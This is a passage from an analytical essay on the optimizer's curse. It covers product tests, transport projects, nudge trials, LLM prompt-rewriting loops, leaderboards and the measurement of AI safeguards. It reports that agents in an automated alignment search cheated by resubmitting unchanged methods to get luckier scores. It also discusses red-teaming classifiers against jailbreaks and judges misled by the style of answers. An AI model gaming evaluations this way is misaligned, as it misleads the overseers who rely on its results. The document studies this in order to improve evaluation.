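Features with strong effects pass whether or not random error raises their estimates, so those estimates are nearly right. A feature with no effect passes only if random error raises its estimate a lot.

Multiplying the last two columns gives s·φ(z), the average error that each tested feature adds to the total. But the company doesn't know μ. Mudd and colleagues say that Lee and Shen's correction combines the bootstrap with plug-in estimates, which use measured effects in place of the true ones. At the usual threshold, plugging noisy effects into s·φ(z) would subtract nearly twice the right amount for features that do nothing, and about 30% too little for features whose true effect lies exactly at the threshold. A reader who wrote to Gelman doubted that Airbnb's correction was very effective. Gelman's reply, *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner’s curse”*,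 recommends a multilevel model, another name for the hierarchical model described earlier.

Kessler similarly shrinks each estimate with a normal prior, then adds up the results for the features that met Amazon's launch criteria in 2023. The shrunken total is 59% smaller than the raw one. The correction also changes the ranking of Amazon's twelve product groups, because some relied more on noisy tests than others. One group rises from sixth place to third, and another loses about half its share of the total. A company that allocates money by the raw totals would therefore give some of it to the wrong teams.

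This shortfall was calculated from a model, not measured. Kessler's 95% intervals for the two totals are far apart (0.97 to 1.03 and 0.39 to 0.43, as shares of the raw total), but neither accounts for uncertainty about the prior. In his simulations, shrinkage reduced the bias unless the true effects were spread more than twice as widely as the company assumed.

A company has to rerun its tests to measure the shortfall. In an earlier version of their paper (2025), Mudd and colleagues compared estimates from 167 experiments at Meta with the results of paired replications. The raw estimates were off by 0.128 percentage points on average, and the estimates from their shrinkage method by 0.101. But shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average even when nobody has selected among them, so the improvement doesn't prove that selection had inflated the raw estimates. The same caveat applies to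 *Improving Treatment Effect Estimators Through Experiment Splitting* (2019), in which a shrinkage method had a 44% lower mean squared prediction error than raw estimates on 226 tests of Facebook's News Feed.

The unadjusted 90% intervals from the 167 experiments had 92% coverage, close to the nominal rate. If the experiments had all been selected as winners and had true effects of one standard error, coverage would have been only about 70%. Either Meta hadn't selected these experiments for their results, or most of them had effects large enough to pass without luck. Mudd and colleagues don't say whether the 167 were launched features, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

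Another check is to compare users who get new features with a holdout group who don't. According to Statsig's *Don't be a Holdout holdout*, a blog post from a seller of testing software, most product teams on Facebook's main app withhold new features from 1–5% of users for six months to measure the combined effect of everything launched. A 5% holdout has about 2.3 times the standard error of a test that splits all users evenly, and a 1% holdout has about five times. Even the larger error is acceptable, since adding up 25 separate test results also multiplies the standard error by five.

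A holdout measures the total effect without selection bias, but that total can differ from the sum of the estimates for reasons other than selection. Users may tire of a feature, and two features together may have a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. To isolate the effect of selection, the company would also have to repeat the original tests on new users. Mudd and colleagues call large-scale replication prohibitively expensive, but repeating the tests for a random sample of launched and rejected features would be enough to estimate the average error in each group.

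### Roads and railways

Transport projects have a worse reputation than product tests. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2009) describes cost overruns and benefit shortfalls of 50% as common, and cost overruns above 100% as not uncommon. Bent Flyvbjerg argued that honest mistakes would be spread more evenly around zero, so the main causes must be optimism and deliberate misstatement.

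Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) showed in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* that choosing among projects with unbiased estimates is enough to make the finished projects disappoint on average, even if the estimates are only one influence on the government's choice.

To see how large the effect of selection could be, Eliasson and Fosgerau took the 461 road and rail investments that competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan for 2010–2021. They treated the official costs and benefits as the true values, added random errors, and selected the 100 projects with the highest estimated ratio of benefit to cost. With typical errors of 30%, the selected projects cost about 15% more than estimated, and their benefits were overestimated by about the same percentage. With errors of 50%, both figures rose to around 30%. They also made a list containing ten copies of each project and selected a tenth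 of the entries. With errors of 40%, costs then exceeded estimates by almost 40%. In 21 studies of actual projects, average overruns ranged from 0% to 50%, so selection alone could produce overruns as large as those observed.

The simulation probably understates the effect in one respect, because the official figures already contain errors and so are likely to vary more than the true values. Eliasson and Fosgerau found that selection causes more disappointment when projects are more alike. But the simulation may overstate the effect in another respect, because real governments don't choose strictly by benefit-cost ratio. Eliasson and Fosgerau cite some studies that found the ratio influenced which projects went ahead and others that found little or no influence.

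Selecting projects by their estimated ratio still produced a much better set than choosing at random, even when the estimates had large errors. However, a government that responds to overruns by demanding a higher ratio will get better projects but larger shortfalls against forecasts, because the ratios of projects that pass a stricter test tend to be more overestimated.

Eliasson and Fosgerau had no outcomes for rejected projects, and they say they can't rule out deception. But they derive a test that needs only finished projects. If selection is the cause and errors are additive, projects with lower actual payoffs should have larger shortfalls, since a weak project needed a larger error to be chosen. Optimism that inflates every estimate by the same amount wouldn't create this pattern, but deception might, because the promoters of weak projects have the most reason to exaggerate.

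Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, later compared the final cost of all 276 Swedish projects finished between 2004 and 2022 with the government's estimate when it approved them. The average overrun was only 4% and the median was 1%, although individual estimates were often far off, with a standard deviation of 22%. In the earlier simulation, errors of that size would have led to an average overrun of about 11%.

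This is probably because the government was hardly selecting projects at this stage. It rarely removes projects from the national plan, and a revision usually drops fewer than five. If every project goes ahead whatever its latest estimate, those with overly favourable estimates are no more likely to be built than the others, and the errors roughly cancel.

The actual choice of projects came earlier, when they first entered the plan. By the time they were ready to build, their estimated costs had risen by almost 60% on average. Half had increases of 20% or less, but a minority with very large increases pulled the average up.

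Selection probably contributed to that rise, but Eliasson describes several other causes. Planners add features to a project once it seems secure. Landowners and municipalities whose cooperation is needed can demand expensive extras. Early estimates also seem to reflect the most common cost instead of the average, which is higher because a few projects become extremely expensive. Such estimates would produce an average overrun even if everyone were honest and there were no selection. Eliasson doubts that Sweden's Transport Administration misstates costs on purpose, since its budget doesn't depend on the estimates for individual projects. Outside promoters may have reason to do so.

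He argues that it matters little which cause dominates, because either way the country should investigate more projects than it can build and cancel those that turn out badly. That is reasonable advice for a transport ministry, but an analyst who wants to correct estimates needs to know which cause dominates, because selection and optimism have opposite implications for the rejected projects. The ministry could find out by continuing to study a random sample of rejected projects until they would be ready to build. Their estimated costs should fall on average if selection is the main cause, but rise under general optimism, as they do for the chosen projects. Such a study would be expensive, since Eliasson and Fosgerau put the cost of the traffic forecast alone at several hundred thousand euros for the largest projects.

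### Nudges in journals and in government

In public policy, the best-documented gap concerns nudges, small changes in how people are informed or offered a choice, such as a reminder letter. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared 126 randomized trials from two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States (government teams that design and test nudges) with 26 trials from academic journals. The government trials covered 23 million people, and the journal trials about 505,000. The average nudge raised the share of people who took the desired action by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials but by only 1.4 points in the government trials.

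The units had kept records of every trial, whatever its result, so publication bias could affect the journal figure but not the government one. Among the academic papers, the best result was within one standard error above the usual significance threshold more than four times as often as it was within one standard error below. DellaVigna and Linos found no such jump in the government trials.

The academic trials were also much smaller, with a median of 484 people per treatment against about 10,000 in government. The typical academic trial could reliably detect effects as small as 6.3 points, and the typical government trial effects as small as 0.8 points, which implies standard errors of about 2.25 and 0.29 points. Suppose a nudge has a true effect of 1.4 points and a journal publishes only significant gains. By Kessler's formula, the average published estimate would be about 5.5 points from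 the smaller trials. It would be 1.4 points from the larger trials, because nearly all of them would find a significant gain.

DellaVigna and Linos also tested other explanations. Academics can't account for the gap by running better trials, because government trials with direct academic involvement had an average effect of only 1.0 point. The nudges themselves differed, and those in the journals more often involved contact in person. In the published analysis, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. (Their 2020 working paper had said that publication bias could account for all of it.)

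This comparison separates selection from a change of setting better than the transport studies do, but not completely. The government trials didn't repeat the academic ones, so nobody knows how much the effect of any particular nudge shrank. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) examines whether effects at scale might also depend on how motivated people already are and on whether a nudge merely moves them from one useful action to another. Repeating a sample of the published trials in their original settings, with thousands of participants, would show how much of the gap remains when only chance differs.

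DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to predict the average effect in the government trials. The median forecast was 4 points, but the median among nudge practitioners was 1.95, fairly close to the true 1.4. DellaVigna and Linos suggest that the other forecasters relied too much on published studies. Practitioners had probably seen more of the failures. They were also predicting the average of all the trials rather than the result of one picked for its high estimate, so the optimizer's curse didn't apply to their forecasts.

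### What a new kind of option can borrow

A discount taken from these records may not suit a team with a new kind of option, such as an untried AI safeguard. Amazon's figure comes from a large number of tests and implies keeping about 41% of a winner's estimate. With a prior mean of zero and equally precise tests, that is right only when the noise variance is about 1.4 times the true variance. If the team's options had the same true spread as Amazon's but its tests had half the standard error, it should keep 74%, and Amazon's discount would make the winner look 44% worse than it is. The gap between 8.7 and 1.4 points is even less suitable as a discount because it compares different nudges.

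The records are more useful for judging how far to trust a stated standard error. At Meta, the original test and its replication measured the same thing in nearly the same way, and the stated intervals proved reliable. Early estimates for Swedish railways relied on unfinished designs and unsurveyed ground, and they were often badly wrong. A blocking rate measured on a random sample of attacks is more like a product test, while an estimate of the harm a safeguard will prevent in its first year is more like an early railway estimate. A team should therefore give the harm estimate a much wider error distribution than the test's standard error suggests, with a long tail on the unfavourable side.

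A prior learned from published successes has the same fault as the forecasters' guess of 4 points. A complete record of tests is probably a better source, even if its options are less like the team's own.

None of these records gives the mean or the true spread for a kind of option that nobody has tried. They also leave out the error that arises when attackers study a safeguard for weaknesses and share them with others. People who receive a reminder letter don't do this, so past shortfalls in nudges, railways and websites don't show how quickly a safeguard's effect will wear off.

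## Experiments on choosing the best-scoring change to an AI system

The optimizer's curse is far easier to study in AI systems than in railways, because researchers can score the rejected options as well as the chosen one and repeat the whole choice many times. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) did this with language models that rewrite their own instructions.

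### A model that rewrites its own instructions

The model starts with a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In each round it receives the current instruction and four questions it got wrong, and it writes four new versions of the instruction. The loop scores all four on a small set of questions, the selection set, and adopts the best one if it scores higher than the current instruction, a rule called greedy acceptance. The loop runs for 20 rounds with the same selection set. Hu and Tang measure real accuracy on 600 held-out questions.

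The main study used two small Qwen models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types, sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types, and solving school maths problems. The selection set had 16, 64 or 256 questions.

Hu and Tang wrote down the design and five hypotheses before the first run. They expected larger selection sets to produce larger real gains and less inflated scores. They also expected greedy acceptance with 16 questions to make the model worse at the banking task, as it seemed to do in earlier exploratory runs. The last two hypotheses compared two stricter acceptance rules with greedy acceptance. They finished the analysis script ten minutes after the runs began, when 16 of the 336 were complete, and they list this among their deviations from the plan.

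The results best supported the hypothesis about honest scores. The final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 selection questions, but by only 1 to 5 points with 256. The table shows averages over eight runs of greedy acceptance.

| Task and model size | Score minus real accuracy, 16 questions | Same, 256 questions | Real gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions |
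|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question types, 1.5 billion | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| Question types, 7 billion | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Bank messages, 1.5 billion | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| School maths, 1.5 billion | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The gap shrank in all four settings, although on bank messages the change just missed statistical significance. On question types, larger selection sets led to larger real gains, but no such effect was detectable on maths. The predicted loss on bank messages didn't appear. With 16 questions, the model's score on bank messages rose by 12.5 points, so the loop's log would have shown steady progress even though real accuracy hardly changed.

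The loop's score was also misleading with a more recent model. Hu and Tang started Qwen3.5-4B with an already competent instruction, which left less room for real gains. With 16 selection questions, the loop's reported gain on question types averaged 14.8 points, but held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

### First-round choices compared with the theory

To predict the overestimate, Hu and Tang split the error in each rewrite's measured gain into two parts:

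$$\hat\Delta_k=\Delta_k+u+\eta_k$$

Here Δ_k is the true gain of rewrite k over the current instruction. The error u is the same for all four rewrites, because the loop compares them with the same instruction on the same questions. The error η_k is specific to rewrite k. The shared error can't change which rewrite scores highest, but it can change whether that rewrite scores higher than the current instruction.

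A rewrite therefore has to pass two selections, and both favour rewrites that scored well by luck. The overestimate from picking the best of four follows the formula given earlier for estimates taken at face value, with s as the standard error of η alone. Requiring a positive measured gain increases the overestimate, especially when most rewrites are harmful. For example, if a single rewrite is truly worse by one standard error, the loop adopts it only 16% of the time, but in those cases the measured gain exceeds the true gain by 1.53 standard errors on average.

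Most rewrites were harmful. Hu and Tang ran separate loops in which they scored every candidate on the held-out questions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task.

These pilot loops also supplied the prior for the prediction. Hu and Tang fixed it before the main runs, then compared predicted and observed overestimates for the 72 rewrites that loops adopted in the first round:

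| Selection questions | Rewrites adopted | Observed overestimate | Predicted overestimate | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 21 | 9.1 | 9.0 | −3.4 to +4.0 |
| 64 | 27 | 3.2 | 3.8 | −2.5 to +1.5 |
| 256 | 24 | 0.1 | 1.3 | −2.7 to +0.4 |

The agreement at 16 questions is partly luck, since a miss of 3 or 4 points would also have fallen within the interval. The errors were larger in single settings. On question types with the smaller model, the overestimate was 1.9 points, against a predicted 5.9, and on bank messages it was 12.9, against a predicted 7.0, though each average comes from only four to six rewrites. Hu and Tang planned this comparison after the main study, so it is weaker evidence than the pre-registered tests. It does show that a prior from one set of runs can predict the average size of the curse in another, which none of the business or transport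 records could show.

### Why reusing the selection set changes the theory

The prediction covers only the first round, because the theory assumes that each choice uses fresh questions. After the first round, the current instruction has already been chosen for its high score on the selection set, and the luck in that score carries over into every later comparison.

Suppose the current instruction has a true accuracy of 60% but got 12 of the 16 selection questions right, or 75%. A new version with a true accuracy of 70% will get about 11 right on average. If the two versions' luck is independent, the loop will reject the better one about three times in four. If both were scored on 16 fresh questions, the better version would win about two times in three. Hu and Tang call this effect lock-in, because the lucky score acts as a hidden threshold. The threshold is lower if the new version is similar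 enough to the old one to get the same lucky questions right.

The data fit this account. With 16 questions, rewrites that replaced an earlier winner were overestimated by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points the theory predicts for fresh questions. These smaller errors still add up, because each adopted rewrite widens the gap between score and real accuracy by exactly the amount of its overestimate. Hu and Tang didn't isolate lock-in experimentally, so other differences between early and late rounds may contribute.

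Drawing new questions every round removes the hidden threshold but doesn't necessarily lead to better results. In a small exploratory test with 64 questions and three runs per method, loops with new questions adopted 33 rewrites, compared with 16 for loops that reused questions, and their real gain was 14.4 points, compared with 21.3. When most rewrites are harmful, each new set of questions gives a bad rewrite another chance to win by luck. This result is only suggestive because the loops with new questions also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from.

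### Stricter rules didn't improve whole runs

If most rewrites are harmful and the scores are noisy, a loop that requires stronger evidence before adopting one should do better. Hu and Tang tested this with two rules. The Bayesian rule used the pilot prior to shrink each measured gain and adopted the best rewrite only if its posterior mean and measured gain were both positive. Select-then-confirm picked the best rewrite on half of the selection set and adopted it only if it also beat the current instruction on the other half.

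Neither the Bayesian rule nor select-then-confirm beat greedy acceptance. With 16 questions, the Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance in real accuracy, averaged over 32 pairs of runs (95% interval −4.3 to +0.1). Select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below, with a standard error of 1.2. With 64 questions, the average real gain across the four settings was 9.3 points for greedy acceptance, 8.6 for select-then-confirm and 8.1 for the Bayesian rule. The study could easily have missed a benefit of a point or two in a single setting, but the pooled interval at 16 questions excludes an average benefit above 0.1 points from the Bayesian rule.

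With 16 questions, greedy acceptance adopted 69 rewrites, 19 of them harmful, while select-then-confirm adopted 31, 5 of them harmful. Select-then-confirm therefore avoided 14 harmful rewrites but also gave up about 24 good or neutral ones, which may explain why it didn't help. The Bayesian rule adopted 50, 15 of them harmful, about the same share as under greedy acceptance. It did worst on the maths task, where its prior came from a single pilot run.

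The same kind of Bayesian rule had worked when Hu and Tang tested it on isolated decisions, each with fresh questions. In that test, greedy decisions based on 16 questions lowered accuracy by 0.47 points on average. The Bayesian rule did 0.77 points better than the greedy decisions, mainly because it adopted a rewrite in 8% of cases instead of 44%. One plausible explanation for the difference is that reusing a selection set already makes greedy acceptance stricter, so adding a threshold mostly blocks improvements.

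All four rewrites were scored on the same questions with about equal precision, so shrinkage couldn't change their order, only whether the loop adopted the top one. The negative result therefore doesn't cover the case where shrinkage should help most, which is choosing between well-tested and barely tested options.

A bigger selection set was the more reliable way to improve real accuracy on question types, but it required 16 times as much evaluation. With a fixed budget, a bigger set means trying fewer options. Hu and Tang showed this with GEPA, a widely used program for improving instructions. With the same number of evaluations, GEPA collected 91 candidate programs when it used 16 selection questions and 9 when it used 256. In this case, the smaller, noisier set inflated the score but did not lead to a worse choice. The real gain on question types was about the same with either set (18.5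 and 19.0 points), but the gain on the selection questions was 45.0 points with the small set and 17.0 with the large one.

### Checking the final gain on unused questions

Hu and Tang also tried leaving the loop unchanged and correcting its report at the end. They scored the original and the current instruction on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number that a loop with 16 selection questions uses to score its candidates.

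| Estimate of the gain, 16 selection questions | Average error | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| The loop's own score | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| The loop's score after shrinkage | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| 64 unused questions | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 unused questions | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Estimating the gain on unused questions removed the average bias, as expected in theory, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points, while the average real gain was 6.2. Part of that error comes from the 300 held-out questions used to measure the real gain. Without that part, the typical error would be about 5 points, and reducing it to 2 would take roughly 430 unused questions.

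Shrinkage needed no extra evaluations and removed most of the average bias, but in individual settings its average error ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. It compares each rewrite with the others in its round, so it can't detect an error that all of them share.

### The best of many private leaderboard entries

Developers also choose the best-scoring of several finished models, and some have published only the winner's score. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test many versions of a model there privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4.

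Singh and colleagues had no access to the private scores, so they simulated the effect of picking the highest. Their paper gives two figures for this effect, a rise of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread and that the real effect is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

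In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena also objects, correctly, that the simulation mixes two effects. If the versions really differ in quality, the top score rises partly because the developer has found a better model, which is what a leaderboard is meant to show. Only the part of the rise due to noise is an overestimate.

To measure the noise alone, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena pointed out that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise, but such noise is enough to cause the optimizer's curse. If those are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. Arena's figure implies a standard error of about 5 points, and so an overestimate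 of about 10. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how precise the scores are when a developer chooses. Both have an interest in the answer, since Arena runs the leaderboard and several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on it.

Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions privately. It labels the winning version's score preliminary until the released model has collected enough new votes. These votes are a fresh test, but they remove the bias completely only if the final score excludes the old ones. If a score combined 3,000 votes from private testing with 2,000 new ones, about 60% of the overestimate would remain.

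### Automated searches for alignment fixes

A search for ways to make a model safer can produce many more options than a company's private tests do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. They trained a small model with each method and ranked the methods by score on three to five safety benchmarks.

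The tests that chose the fixes were separate from the tests that scored them for some results but not for others:

| Result | What chose the method | Separate from the scoring test? |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement on the main safety benchmarks | The same benchmarks | No |
| Top-ranked method on a hidden benchmark | The main benchmarks | Yes |
| Behaviour in simulated conversations (the Petri audit) | The main and hidden benchmarks | Yes |
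| Hidden benchmark, with a larger model | The main benchmarks and the hidden one, on the smaller model | Partly |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.8 in the Petri audit | The Petri audit | No |

In separate tests, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten kinds of misbehaviour, and the chosen methods did better in almost every Petri comparison. This shows that the improvements are real, though they may be smaller than on the main benchmarks.

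The comparison with human researchers is weaker. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which people had submitted ideas, but it was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases its score upward. If all the methods were equally good and had independent errors, the best of 150 would score about 2.6 standard errors too high. The best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per problem, would score about 1 standard error too high. The human researchers also couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest.

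In the experiment on the early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent tried more than 50 sets of training data and reached a Petri score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% is the highest score from the audit that guided the search, so a fresh audit would probably give a lower score.

Some agents deliberately exploited the noise in the scores. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model" in its reasoning. One of these reruns reached the top three on its leaderboard, though no cheating attempt became a reported result. An automated search can therefore make the curse worse than you would expect from the number of distinct options, unless researchers count every rerun or average it with the earlier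 runs.

### From task accuracy to safeguards

Hu and Tang's loops most resemble tuning a single safeguard, for example by having a model rewrite the instructions of a classifier that screens requests. A developer doing this would also reuse a set of labelled requests, so the same kind of gap should appear. Choosing once among five different safeguards is more like the isolated decisions, where the Bayesian rule helped. The rule's failure over whole runs is therefore not a strong reason for a team making that choice to avoid it.

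The sizes of these overestimates shouldn't carry over to safeguards, because they depend on how often two versions give different answers and on how much the versions truly differ. A good safeguard rarely fails, so even an overestimate much smaller than 13 points can mislead. Suppose ten classifiers each let through 1% of attacks, and a team tests each one on a different set of 1,000 attacks. The best-scoring classifier will let through about 5.5 attacks on average instead of 10. The team will then overestimate its blocking rate by less than half a percentage point, but will estimate its residual risk at little more than half the true figure.

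Hu and Tang's tasks also had answers that a program could mark right or wrong. Safeguard tests often rely on graders to judge how harmful an answer is and on red-teamers who differ in skill. Both add noise, and under Hu and Tang's model, the overestimate is larger if the extra noise differs between options. None of the experiments measured the harm prevented or the cost, so they don't test the remaining steps of a cost-effectiveness estimate.

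Testing on a separate set of questions also can't reveal an error that the set shares with the selection set. When Chen and colleagues let the agents optimise a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, so they used several and kept another hidden. Some safety problems have no good benchmark, so people or AI systems must judge whether a fix works. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on such problems could contain systematic errors that both the agents and their human reviewers miss. A second review by the same kinds of judges would then probably approve the same flawed fix.

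## What repeated tests show about AI safeguards

In large tests of safeguards, another language model usually scores the answers, and its mistakes are only one source of error. How much a team should discount a safeguard's score depends on the combined size of the errors from all sources and on which of them more testing would reduce.

### Seeds, prompts and judges

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small models 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one verdict. For the model Larsen studied most closely, a single answer matched the majority verdict 92.5% of the time.

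Most of this noise averages out in a large test. If 7.5% of verdicts differ from the majority, variation between runs contributes a standard error of at most 2.7 percentage points to a refusal rate based on 100 requests, and at most 0.9 points to one based on 876 requests.

A judge can also give the same answer different scores. In general evaluations of language models, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) attributes 44.7% of the variance in single scores to noise between repeated calls to the judge. Averaging four calls would cut that share to about 17%. This noise hardly affects an average over hundreds of answers, but it can matter when a result depends on a handful of successful attacks, because one verdict can change the count noticeably.

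Disagreement between different judges is a bigger problem. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judge models score 141 answers to requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, with several wordings of the judges' instructions. Leaving out smaller terms, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_I^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_J^2}{M}+\frac{\sigma_{IJ}^2}{NM}+\frac{\sigma_{PJ}^2}{PM}$$

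for N answers, M judges and P wordings. The four terms stand for differences between answers, differences in how strict the judges are, disagreements about particular answers, and judges' different reactions to the wording. Messing's estimates for the full set of judges and wordings were:

| Source | Share of variance | Do more answers reduce it? | Do more judges reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictness of judges | 43.8% | No | Yes |
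| Differences between answers | 20.8% | Yes | No |
| Disagreement about particular answers | 16.7% | Yes | Yes |
| Judges' reactions to wording | 12.4% | No | Yes |
| Everything else | 6.3% | Partly | Partly |

Even an unlimited number of answers would lower the standard error by at most a quarter. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks in general. On MT-Bench, a test of chat models, *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes over 94% of the variance in the overall score to differences between judges. Messing's exact shares are less certain because they come from three judges who disagreed mainly about the eight or nine borderline answers (6% of the total).

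In Messing's applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. Suppose a team reports a standard error of 3 points and the true spread among safeguards is 6 points. The team would then keep 80% of a safeguard's measured lead over the average. If its standard error is understated to the same degree, the real one is between 6.4 and 10 points, and the team should keep only 26% to 47% of that lead.

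That correction is too strong when one judge scores every safeguard, because a strict judge lowers all the scores. But some of a judge's errors favour one safeguard over another. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that the share of harmful answers a judge missed rose by up to 24 percentage points when only the style of the answers changed. A safeguard that makes answers sound more cautious could therefore rise several places in the ranking without preventing any harm.

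Judges can also make safeguards look too weak. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked 6,642 answers that an automated judge had marked as harmful and agreed that only 1,437 (22%) were harmful. (The paper mistakenly swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) Four other judges did only slightly better than chance on a balanced selection of these answers. These results don't show the judges' error rate in ordinary use, because people labelled only answers that the first judge had marked as harmful, which made the sample hard.

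A judge's mistakes do more damage when a test repeats the same request many times. If the judge wrongly marks one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful, then 1,000 harmless answers have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. An automated red team that keeps the answer with the highest harm score picks the maximum of many noisy estimates. The optimizer's curse then exaggerates the attack's strength, and a safeguard that faced more attempts looks worse than an equally effective one that faced fewer.

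### HiBayES and small samples

Evaluators can estimate several of these sources together with a hierarchical model. The UK AI Security Institute has published software for this, which Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, describe. It treats repeated attempts as belonging to a question, questions to a subject, and subjects to a broader domain. In the simplest of their models, domain j has n_j questions, of which the AI system answers y_j correctly:

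$$y_j\sim\text{Binomial}(n_j,p_j),\qquad \log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}=\theta_j,\qquad \theta_j\sim N(\mu,\sigma^2)$$

This is the earlier shrinkage model applied to log-odds, with μ as the overall mean and σ as the true spread between domains.

The first example is a capability test in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Pooling all the questions gives about 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two domains, with an interval wide enough to cover both. Similarly, if a safeguard faced thousands of easy attacks and a few dozen hard ones, its pooled blocking rate would mostly reflect the easy attacks, and the standard error would be misleadingly small.

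Luettgau and colleagues recommend the method for tests with fewer than 20 results per group, where conventional standard errors are unreliable. A follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, found that methods that ignore the grouping can produce spurious differences between models. It also used the hierarchical model to estimate how much extra reasoning helps on a test of AI agents. These estimates were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from resampling whole groups.

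With so little data, though, the prior for σ matters a lot. Under the prior in the coding example, domains typically differ by about 0.1 in log-odds, which is two or three percentage points for a success rate near 50%. That example had thousands of answers, which easily outweighed the prior. A team that used the same prior for a test with a dozen attacks of each kind would estimate nearly the same blocking rate for every kind, almost regardless of the results.

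HiBayES could include the red team as another level, but its published examples don't, and neither Larsen nor Messing used human attackers. Estimating how much results vary between red teams would require several teams to test the same safeguard independently, which is expensive.

### Shrinking the best classifier's score

Cunningham and colleagues compared four classifier systems, and their results are noisy even after hundreds of thousands of attempts. They report how many serious failures red-teamers found but give no standard errors. If failures occur independently, the standard error of the logarithm of a failure rate is about 1/√k, where k is the number of failures. The production-grade system had one failure, so its standard error is about 1, which is a factor of 2.7 in the rate. An exact 95% interval for that rate runs from 0.1 to 28 failures per million attempts.

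The next table applies the shrinkage formula to the logarithms of the rates, once with a true spread of a factor of 1.5, as might hold for small variations on one design, and once with a factor of 3. The mean, calculated from the four systems, is 11.7 failures per million attempts with the smaller spread and 10.1 with the larger.

| System | Failures per million attempts | Standard error (factor) | Corrected, spread of 1.5 | Corrected, spread of 3 |
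|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 19 | 1.3 | 16 | 18 |
| Exchange classifier | 9 | 2.0 | 11 | 9 |
| Two-stage cascade | 9 | 1.6 | 10 | 9 |
| Production grade | 5 | 2.7 | 10 | 7 |

With a spread of 1.5, the team should keep only 14% of the production-grade system's lead on the logarithmic scale. Its expected failure rate is then twice the reported one and about the same as the cascade's. With a spread of 3, the team should keep 55% of the lead, and the system remains ahead with a rate about 40% above the reported one. The normal approximation is rough for a single failure, but the exact distribution of the count gives nearly the same corrected rates for this system.

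The true standard errors are probably larger because failures tend to come in clusters. A red-teamer who has found one weakness may quickly find others like it. The failure count also depends on the grader. If the grader had scored one answer slightly lower, the only attack that beat the production-grade system might have fallen short of the required six questions, leaving no recorded failures.

Better safeguards are also harder to measure because they fail less often. A red team must find 25 failures to bring the standard error down to about 20% of the failure rate. At the production-grade system's reported rate, that would take about 5 million attempts and 43,000 hours. Anthropic's testers made 198,000 attempts in 1,736 hours. Even with equal testing, the system with the fewest failures tends to have the largest relative error, so shrinkage tends to affect it most.

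### First and later measurements

Anthropic has published figures for several generations of these classifiers. In the first paper, Sharma and colleagues reported that the classifiers stopped a diverse set of attacks in automated tests, including strategies that were new to them. When human red-teamers later attacked a re-implementation of that design, they found the 13 serious failures in the table. Four of these worked on all eight questions, drawing answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Those four took an average of 27 hours to find.

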